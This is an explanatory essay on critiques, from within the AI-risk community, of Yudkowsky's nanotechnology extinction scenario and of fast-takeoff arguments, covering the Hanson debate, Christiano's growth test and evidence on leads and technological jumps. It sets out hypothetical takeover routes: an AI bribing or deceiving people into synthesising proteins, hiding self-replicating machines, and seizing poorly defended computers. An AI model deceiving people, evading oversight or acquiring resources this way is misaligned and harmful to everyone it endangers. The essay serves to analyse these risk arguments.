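# Fast takeoff and nanotechnology in AI doom scenarios: the critiques from within the AI-risk community

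## What is the scenario, and who disputes it?

Most warnings about artificial intelligence leave open how an AI would kill people, but one account is unusually specific. In it, an AI becomes far more capable than any human in a short time and works out, mostly by thinking, how to build machines the size of bacteria. Commercial laboratories make the first parts without knowing what they are for, the machines copy themselves across the planet, and everyone dies at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has told versions of this story since 2006. Some of its harshest critics agree with him that AI could be catastrophic, and argue with him on the websites where he publishes.

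### The story and its history

The version that critics usually quote appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would kill everyone. In the second item, Yudkowsky claims that a powerful enough mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world could soon stop depending on human infrastructure. In his example, which uses nanotechnology, the AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a firm that turns them into proteins and ships them back. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a first-stage nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and take carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. These multiply, perhaps clump into tiny rockets or jets to ride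 the jetstream, enter human bloodstreams and wait for a timer. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such an AI looks at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

Yudkowsky uses "diamondoid" as advocates of nanotechnology do, to mean any stiff, diamond-like solid, whereas chemists use the word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

The story supports a larger argument about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again. In his next item, Yudkowsky says that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", and several of the danger thresholds he lists there depend on whether an AI is smart enough to build a nanosystem. If the first serious failure can kill everyone within days, there is no second attempt. A slower or clumsier attack might leave room for one,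 so the details matter even to people with no particular interest in nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (2008) first set the story out in a chapter drafted in 2006 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI begins by solving the protein folding problem, which is how to predict the three-dimensional shape a chain of amino acids will take, well enough to write DNA for new proteins that do particular jobs. It emails the sequences to laboratories, some of which already claimed 72-hour turnaround in 2006, and finds a person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins assemble into a primitive "wet" nanosystem, which resembles a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins to order. It takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and builds a more advanced system, which then builds a better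 one. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take about a week.

He did not insist on the particulars. He wrote that the scenario was "strictly something I am thinking of", and that a mind running a million times faster than his own would have about 19,500 subjective years in that week to think of something better. The AI needs "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world at large scale and at its own speed. Molecular machinery suits the purpose because its basic operations are fast and atoms are ready-made, precise parts.

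The ending has changed since the 2008 chapter, in which an AI with this technology rearranges the matter of the solar system to suit its goals, and people die because they are made of that matter. The hidden machines and the timer appear only in the later version. Yudkowsky also remarks in 2022 that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. His point is fair but partial, because his plan calls for new proteins that perform chosen functions, and predicting the shape of a natural protein is only part of that.

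The newest restatement is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In this version, the machines drift invisibly through the air until almost everyone has inhaled at least one, then all release botulinum toxin at once. A millionth of a gram of the toxin is lethal. The supplement also describes a scenario in which people die without being attacked, because the machines consume the biosphere for raw materials. It cites a calculation by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas that suitable replicators could black out the sky in less than three days.

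### Five steps

Few critics attack the whole story. They pick a link, so it helps to have the links apart:

1. The AI improves rapidly, from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
2. It designs molecular machines largely by reasoning, with little experiment.
3. Existing laboratories make the first parts, and an unwitting person combines them.
4. Those parts build replicators, which multiply unnoticed.
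5. The replicators strike everywhere at once.

The scenario requires all five steps, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole scenario about 33 per cent. Yudkowsky's answer, already in the 2008 chapter, is that an AI whose path is blocked will choose another. That may well be right, but it supports a broader claim than the five-step scenario.

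### The terms

The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a beginner's guide on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. In the disputes over the scenario, the word means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including persuasion and planning.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, or "foom", lasts hours to months, with little visible change in the world beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, which may still last only a few years, weaker AI transforms research and the economy before superintelligence arrives. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known gradualist, has proposed a test for gradual takeoff: world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about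 every 25 years, so even his gradual path would be unprecedented in economic history.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky explains it using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942. A chain of fissions dies out if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

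Suppose that each improvement to an AI sets off *k* further improvements on average. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all (the sum 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*)), and then the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the total has no limit, so a tiny difference in the quality of the research determines whether the improvements die out or keep multiplying. How fast they multiply also depends on the delay between steps. Fermi's nuclear pile was controllable only because a small share of its neutrons arrived several seconds late. Yudkowsky notes that without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second.

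The analogy shows how steady work by researchers could lead to a sudden jump, but it gives no reason to think that AI will behave this way. Fermi had calculated beforehand that his pile would reach *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers, but Yudkowsky's chapter has no such calculation for AI.

Molecular nanotechnology, or atomically precise manufacturing, is proposed machinery that builds products by placing reactive molecules at chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains it with a Lego analogy. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and hoping that they join up. A ribosome sticks together small, preassembled sets of bricks. Mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules, would put each brick exactly where the builder wants it. A nanofactory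 is a proposed device that would use mechanosynthesis to make large products, including more nanofactories.

A replicator is any machine or organism that makes copies of itself. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, can double in about twenty minutes with plenty of food. One cell in warm soup at noon could become two million by seven in the evening, still far too few to see, and four trillion by two in the morning. The scenario relies on the same exponential growth, and the supplement takes from Drexler a doubling time of one hour for artificial replicators. At that rate, a single machine would have more than eight billion descendants after 33 hours, and their number would grow another thousandfold about every ten hours.

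Bacteria stop multiplying when they run out of food. The scenario's replicators would avoid this limit by living on sunlight and air, as algae largely do. Algae can double in less than a day, and Yudkowsky and Soares see them as proof that microscopic solar-powered factories are possible. Others draw the opposite lesson from living things. A commenter on *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post, repeated a physics professor's joke that "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." Grey goo is an old name for replicators that devour everything.

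### What "lower bound" claims

Yudkowsky presents the nanotechnology story as his "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence would kill everyone, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this, and whatever it really did would be at least as effective. He is not predicting that an AI would choose nanotechnology. The 2025 supplement says that an AI might find something faster, and that the guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument.

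But even a lower bound has to be justified. Yudkowsky illustrates this in the 2008 chapter, in a passage about something else. An engineer can say that a bridge will carry at least thirty tons without knowing the exact load at which it would collapse, but justifying even that claim rigorously may take most of the theory needed to calculate the exact load. By the same standard, anyone who offers the five steps as something a superintelligence could *at least* do is committed to each of them. If one fails, an AI might still win in some other way, but that way needs its own argument.

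The support for this lower bound is also uneven. In 2022 Yudkowsky appeals to "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology could do, by which he means the work of Drexler and those who followed him, as the supplement shows. Drexler tried to be conservative. For instance, he analysed computers with sliding diamond rods because in 1992 those were easier to reason about than electronic ones at the same scale. Such calculations address what physics permits a finished machine to do, but not how quickly an AI could get from a beaker of proteins to that machine. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* presents it only as a "best guess" that a superintelligence could do this quickly, because the task seems to require mostly thought and the testing would not take very long. So at least the part of the lower bound about research is a conjecture.

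### The disputants

Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it takes AI risk seriously. MIRI published many of the early papers. Three other research organisations have supplied evidence, mostly on the speed of takeoff. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded, looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, models how far AI could speed up AI research, and Epoch AI gathers data on computing power, algorithms and what AI systems can do.

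Yudkowsky and Soares defend the scenario. Its nanotechnology comes from Drexler, but he disagrees with them about AI. He has argued for a future of many specialised AI services rather than one all-powerful agent.

The most thorough critic of the nanotechnology is titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale. When asked why the critique covered so little about AI risk in general, titotal replied that it was only ever an investigation of one proposed method of killing people. Another pseudonymous writer, bhauth, argues from chemistry and engineering that artificial replicators would have difficulty outperforming living cells.

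*For FAI* ("FAI" is short for friendly AI), a post by someone who worked in materials research, makes a narrower complaint. It argues that nanotechnology is a burdensome detail, one that makes a story sound more plausible while making it less probable. It compares building nanotechnology by mixing bottled chemicals to making any Lego structure you want by shaking the bin blindfolded. The post still agrees with its target that AI is worth worrying about, and its writer was "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and killing its enemies.

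Christiano, a critic of the fast takeoff scenario, expects useful but limited AI to change the world visibly before any superintelligence exists. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Since he considers both outcomes possible, the disagreement is about which one to prepare for first.

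Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the closest of these critics to a general sceptic. He and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog in 2008, and MIRI later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought AI could go from human-like to superintelligent in anything from a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single inventor leaves everyone else behind.

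## Could one AI project improve itself far ahead of the rest of the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect machines eventually to do most of the world's mental work, and Hanson accepts that an AI economy could grow much faster than today's. They disagree about whether one project could get so far ahead that everyone else together couldn't stop it. Yudkowsky thinks this could happen, and the five-step scenario depends on his being right, or nearly right. If the leading AI were only slightly ahead, other people would have AIs of similar ability and could use some of them to watch for suspicious protein orders.

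### Yudkowsky's case for a local jump

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe what he expected. In his scenario, a small team much like other AI teams combines published results with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then improves so quickly that nobody else can catch up.

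Much of this argument rests on Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is mostly architecture, meaning the general design that lets a system learn, and much less the stock of things the system knows. On this view, a system with a good architecture would need only a few programmers to teach it at first, and could later learn from the data available online.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, he points out that the two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but only humans build cities. He thinks general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in place. He calls this a light suggestion, since the two lines separated long enough ago for a good deal of adaptation. In another post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he offers a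 different explanation, in which evolution happened on one improvement that put another within reach, and so on, though he admits that his sample size is one.

Yudkowsky's case rests mostly on recursive self-improvement. Evolution produces better wolves, but they don't make evolution work better. Scientists improve technology using brains with the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. In both cases, whatever does the improving, which Yudkowsky calls the protected level, stays almost unchanged. Rare exceptions, such as sex in biology and science in human history, have altered the process itself, and he thinks everything went faster afterwards. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own design would have no protected level.

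In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compares this to compound interest. A friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments. He collects $5,000 in ten years and $50,000 in a century. If he reinvested the payments at the same 5 per cent, he would make about $6,300 in ten years and about $1.3 million in a century. *Hard Takeoff* puts the same point in symbols. Let *y* be a system's ability, *t* time and *m* a fixed rate. Under constant effort from outside, *y* = *mt*. When the system uses its own ability to improve itself, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows as e^(*mt*).

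A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't determine whether growth is fast or slow. The bond, for example, compounds but still takes fourteen years to double in value.

Yudkowsky, however, doesn't expect the rate to stay constant. He expects self-improvement either to die out or to run away, like the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. He thinks an AI would speed up at a pace people find comfortable only if returns diminished in exactly the right way, a narrow target he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole". He also agrees that most self-improving programs stall. For example, an optimising compiler, which turns source code into efficient machine code, can compile its own source code. The new version runs faster but applies the same optimisations, so a second pass gains nothing.

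Another reader of the same post pointed out that an AI starts at a human pace, because people do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and for some time after that it depends on human industry for its parts. Its starting speed therefore isn't random, which weakens the keyhole argument. A later jump is still possible, but a period of growth at a human pace would be much less of a coincidence.

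More hardware could also provide the jump. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger machine. An AI below the critical point could cross it just by adding hardware, as a uranium pile can by growing larger. Hominid brains took about five million years to become five times larger, whereas an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

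By the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had written that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. This makes his position easier to defend than if it required a jump within a week, but two years would give competitors much more time to copy what the leader was doing.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. The company plans to keep its improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

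The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had more foresight than almost anyone, had chosen the most powerful invention of his century, and had a skilled team. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

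Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He had in mind the origin of life and the origin of human minds, two cases in which something new did take over the world. Hanson preferred to look at what happened each time human growth sped up. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers moving into new territory and half from their neighbours copying them. Industry gave Edinburgh and northern Europe an advantage, but they needed a large economy around them, and other places could copy what they did. Hanson attributed the pioneers' shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected that to continue.

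Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory that the great accelerations come from changes to the protected level. Of five major events in the early fossil record, perhaps two fit. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to derive such predictions and that biological history was too complicated for them. Hanson had a good answer, asking why the next change of this kind should cause an acceleration if such changes didn't cause the past ones.

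Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about this because they trust different kinds of knowledge. Commenting on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson said he took his own main concepts from the economic literature on growth. Economists have long tested those concepts, but only on economies made of people. Yudkowsky's theory applies directly to a mind that redesigns itself, but it has no established record.

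Their most concrete disagreement was about how easily AI systems could trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard for AIs with different designs. Two AIs might each form a concept of an apple but store it in what amounted to different languages. In 2011, he compared AI projects to species, which share genes internally but otherwise evolve separately. Hanson replied that every new technology starts out in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on standards, and that builders who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can use each other's improvements. He also insisted that an AI would need a lot of content as well as a good design, and would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

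Hanson guessed that an AI would have to increase its capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or at least sixty doublings, to go in a week from unimportant to able to take over the world. At its present growth rate, world output would take 1,500 years to double sixty times. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had misread him, and that he expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that.

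The correction makes the jump smaller, but only by attributing much of the AI's gain in power to nanotechnology. The scenario then depends less on the fast takeoff and more on its second and third steps. Hanson's figure also has a weakness, because he measured capability by something like economic output. An AI doesn't have to outproduce the world to defeat it, just as a small army can conquer a rich country and a thief can steal things he couldn't make.

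Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting rapid gains was that human thinking has obvious flaws. He thought that scientists spend most of their time on false leads and silly ideas, and that avoiding these would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can notice a flaw in something without knowing how to build it. He could see that a car's bumper was too heavy, for example, but had no idea how to make a car.

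Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the dispute in a form that evidence could settle. He proposed that what matters is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He wanted each side to draw a curve for this return and state which curves history has already ruled out. He discussed the evolution of hominids, Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs.

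This was a useful step, because "recursive" and "diminishing" can each describe a wide range of curves. But the evidence mostly comes from below or near human ability, and returns could be high up to the human level and low above it, or the reverse. Hominid evolution can show that there was no barrier on the way to human intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens beyond that level.

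Hanson's view had changed little when he returned to the subject in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that each task uses many specialised modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He compared people who fear a superintelligent project to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square.

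He also stated his objection to recursion more precisely than before. Suppose better software does make it easier to write better software. If the feedback works nearly as well for everyone else, then everyone speeds up and the project gains little on the others. It could keep its inventions secret, but then it would lose the money it could have made by selling them. So even if AI does speed up AI research, anyone who claims that one project will leave the others behind also has to explain why the others can't use the same feedback.

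### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by starting with the rules and playing against itself, without studying any human games. It used one neural network where earlier versions had used two, and became superhuman in three days on four of Google's specialised chips. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side, because the program got better after DeepMind discarded all the Go knowledge that people had developed over centuries and taught to children from an early age.

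Yudkowsky also argued that if AI really needed specialised parts from a whole market of suppliers, a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to pull so far ahead with such a simple system. He added that Go programs had gone from losing to every professional to being far beyond them in about two years, without recursive self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against this, and thought the world had turned out to be more extreme than his own side of the debate had claimed.

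AlphaGo Zero did not change Hanson's mind. He said computer scientists had already found many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a straight line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. He had never claimed that all such tools had been found, only that simple tools would not be enough for the range of tasks in a whole economy. Most large software systems, he argued, combine many tools in complicated ways, and the difficulty is in managing all the detail.

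Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the importance of architecture. A Go program that does better without centuries of human knowledge is some evidence against a theory that puts accumulated content first. Hanson protects the theory by moving the test to systems as broad as an economy, none of which existed in 2017. But Go has exact rules and an unambiguous score, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Few problems outside games offer these conditions. Yudkowsky acknowledged the point about self-play, but answered that people had needed centuries to learn Go under the same conditions.

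AlphaGo Zero gave less support to the idea of a lasting lead. In May 2018, about seven months after DeepMind's announcement, Facebook released an open-source program based on the same method, and that program had won all fourteen of its games against professionals. When an insight is simple enough to replace centuries of knowledge, rivals can copy it too. If Yudkowsky is right that a few deep insights matter most, a project can stay ahead only by keeping them secret or by growing faster than others can copy them.

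### How much room is there above the brain?

Both men assumed that machines could eventually think much more efficiently than people. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware on LessWrong, disputed this in 2022, arguing that the brain is already close to the physical limits for a computer of its size and power. If so, an AI couldn't become a thousand times more powerful overnight by rewriting its software on the same machine. It would need more chips and electricity, which take time to obtain and are hard to hide.

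Yudkowsky's argument starts from a law of thermodynamics, which requires a computer at room temperature to give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit of information it erases. In his 2008 chapter, he estimated that one operation at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, uses more than a million times as much energy. He concluded that physics would allow a brain the size of a human's to run a million times faster.

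Cannell replied that a synaptic operation does far more than erase one bit. The minimum also applies only to a computer that can tolerate frequent errors. If heat flips a bit with probability roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds it in place, then keeping errors to one in 10¹⁵ takes about 35 *kT*, or fifty times the minimum. A synapse also does something like multiplying continuous signals, which would take a digital circuit many bit operations. And much of the brain's energy goes into moving signals along its wiring. He thought these factors together largely eliminate the million-fold gap.

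Critics attacked the estimate for wiring in particular, because it assumes a wire that uses more energy for every nanometre a signal travels. An optical fibre can carry a signal for kilometres without doing so. Even if Cannell is right about energy, a 100-megawatt data centre has five million times the power of a brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Its owner can increase speed by using more electricity, which no animal could do because its head can't get rid of the heat.

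His argument also barely addresses whether the brain performs the right operations. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post, argued similarly that if a program is 25 per cent efficient, you can double its efficiency only twice. This is true once the best method is known, but the large gains come from changing the method. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting algorithm needs about 20 million. Measuring the energy used per comparison would not reveal this difference. Nobody knows how far the brain's methods are from the best possible ones, so Cannell's limit does not rule out the biggest potential source of a sudden gain. The limit is a stronger argument against a brain in a basement than against one in a data centre.

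### A jump from a new kind of AI

According to *IABIED*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the two used to argue from a fairly sudden foom but have since tried to adopt a much broader view. By contrast, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain learns, defended the "brain in a basement" scenario in a 2025 essay, almost as Yudkowsky had first described it.

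Byrnes accepts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, may improve smoothly, but he doesn't expect them to become superintelligent. He thinks a different kind of AI will, one that learns roughly as the human cortex does. Researchers haven't yet found the algorithm for this, but he thinks it is fairly simple. He reasons that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet with essentially the same brains they invented mathematics, built rockets and ran companies, without anyone more advanced to imitate. So some compact learning method must be able to do all this on the power of a dim light bulb.

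Language models wouldn't lead gradually to such a system, because it would develop separately from them. Early versions would do worse than the language models of the day, and few people would pay attention to them. Once the system began to do impressive things, Byrnes guesses, reaching superintelligence would take only zero to thirty more person-years of research. It might also need very little computing power. The system could therefore become superintelligent before anyone had time to copy it, and even before it had done much to improve itself.

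This version avoids several of Hanson's objections. One firm wouldn't have to outpace a thriving industry at the same work, because the industry is working on something else. Smooth progress in language models is also not evidence against this version.

The human record, however, supports Hanson at least as well as it supports Byrnes. People with modern brains lived for a very long time with stone tools, and a person raised alone today would not invent calculus. The difference since then is the stock of knowledge people inherit, which Hanson also credits for our advantage over chimpanzees. Byrnes can answer that an AI could read all of that knowledge in a short time. That seems right, but learning what people know quickly doesn't show that the AI could then go far beyond it.

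The history of AI also gives little support to the guess of thirty person-years. In 1986, researchers showed how to train multilayer neural networks by backpropagation, which laboratories still use. But neural networks didn't win the main image-recognition contest until 2012, after much larger datasets, faster chips and many small improvements. A brain-like algorithm might be different, since its inventors would start with today's chips and data, but their rivals would have these too, along with language models that could help copy the result.

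Whether one project could pull far ahead therefore depends on how long it would take to get from a promising prototype to a superintelligence, and nobody can measure that until someone finds the algorithm. The human brain shows that a compact and general learner is possible, but not that one team could take that step in a few months.

### The record since 2008

Language models have developed in ways that neither side of the original debate expected. They use one fairly simple architecture for translation, programming, law and medicine, without a separate module for each. In 2008, Hanson still had hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, but that approach has since fallen far behind. As late as 2014, he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities. Yudkowsky has said that deep learning generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had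 defended against Hanson implied.

But language models get their abilities by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which is close to what Hanson said an AI would have to do. They are also very expensive to train. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is more than a small project in a basement could afford. Laboratories need customers and investors to pay for such projects, so they can't easily work in secret for a few years.

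Yudkowsky's prediction about trade has fared worst. Competing laboratories use variants of the same architecture, hire each other's staff and build on each other's papers. Some train their models on a rival model's outputs. This is a direct trade in what an AI has learned, and it doesn't always require the rival's consent.

Leads have been short as a result. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no model clearly challenged it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about a year later. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and let anyone download it. These are dates of public release, and a laboratory may have something better that it hasn't released. But at the present pace of progress, a secret lead would have to be several times longer than the public ones to resemble the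 basement scenario.

The value of a lead depends on that pace. Suppose a rival reaches each level of ability *L* months after the leader, and ability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a six-month lead and a doubling every year, that factor is only 1.4. For the same lead to make the leader a thousand times more capable, ability would have to double every eighteen days. To fit Hanson's sixty doublings into six months, it would have to double every three days.

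Short leads are therefore strong evidence against a runaway project while people set the pace of research. They are much weaker evidence if AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls from a year to a few weeks, because a six-month lead would then span several doublings. Hanson's reply still applies in that case, since rivals would have AI researchers too and could speed up soon after the leader did. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its few months to gain something the others couldn't copy, such as a weapon or control of most of the world's chips.

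## Would smaller advances give warning before a takeoff?

A six-month lead is most dangerous if the leader's AI can do things that an AI six months older couldn't do at all. Paul Christiano thinks this is unlikely. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) starts from the common observation that before anyone makes a technology that works very well, someone usually makes a version that works slightly worse. A slightly worse version of a world-conquering AI would still be extraordinarily useful. Christiano therefore expects weaker AI to transform the economy before anyone builds a superintelligence, which would give people some time to notice the danger and test remedies.

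### Christiano's growth test

Much of the argument is economic. Suppose a firm could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. An army could likewise have bought a large advantage before anyone could buy an overwhelming one. If investors pay attention, someone will exploit each stage along the way.

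This is the reasoning behind Christiano's test, which is whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He expects that it will, and that it will also double over eight years before it doubles over two. He guessed that AI that could raise growth to about 50 per cent a year would come some years before AI that could raise it to 100 per cent.

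Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which is confusing because Nick Bostrom had already used the term differently. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale. Christiano also says that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because the effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence, which gradualists usually expect to arrive later.

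Past growth gives the test some support. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists rough estimates of how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and later ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Growth then slowed after 1975. On these figures, no doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it. In a fast takeoff, the doubling time would fall from about 25 years to less than one.

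Daniel Kokotajlo, then working with AI Impacts, looked at one possible exception. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, though it hadn't doubled over the previous 1,200 years. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and the 1,200 years ending in 1200 did include a doubling, so the case doesn't technically count. A recovery from a medieval slump would also be a weak precedent for AI.

### How sudden a slow takeoff could look

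Christiano's four years might not feel like much of a warning. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows why by treating AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. Counting from the year in which AI catches up:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
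|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

In the last year, total output doubles. Over the four years before that, it rises from about 1.01 to 2, just short of a doubling, so this takeoff narrowly fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If human output grew by even half a per cent a year, total output would more than double over those four years and the takeoff would count as slow.

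Either way, people would notice little at first. Three years before AI matches the whole human workforce, it produces less than 4 per cent of output, and growth looks ordinary. Growth of 7 per cent would make headlines, but many countries have grown that fast. Only the last two years would look unprecedented in economic history.

If AI output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people did. Total output would have risen by just an eighth over the previous four years. So in this simple model, the result of the test depends mostly on whether AI output grows more or less than threefold a year.

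*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* similarly uses Mount Everest to illustrate that continuous change can still be steep. The mountain's face is continuous, since no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is dangerously steep to ski down. Tom Davidson, whose forecast the essay discusses, expected AI to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

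### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts investigated whether inventions usually have slightly worse predecessors. It measured a jump by how many years of ordinary progress a single event delivered at once. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 300, the jump would be 150 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covered 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once, and another five contributed between ten and a hundred years.

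Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Discover magazine put the jump at about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. According to AI Impacts, the speed of travel across the Atlantic jumped at least seven times, twice by more than a century of progress. But penicillin, a famous breakthrough, did not cause a jump of even ten years in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

The researchers chose trends in which they suspected a large jump, so AI Impacts (2015) calls the result a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Even so, at most ten of the 37 trends had a large one. A trend followed for a century or more also has many chances to jump, whereas the scenario requires a jump at one particular stage of AI. This evidence favours Christiano, though large jumps are too common to rule one out.

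Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate complicates the comparison with AI. A sudden 50 per cent improvement counts as a jump of about 80 years if the technology had been improving by half a per cent a year, but only seven months if it had been doubling every year. In a field that doubles yearly, a ten-year jump would require a thousandfold improvement. AI could therefore make a leap that mattered a great deal without it qualifying as a discontinuity.

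### From chimpanzees to humans

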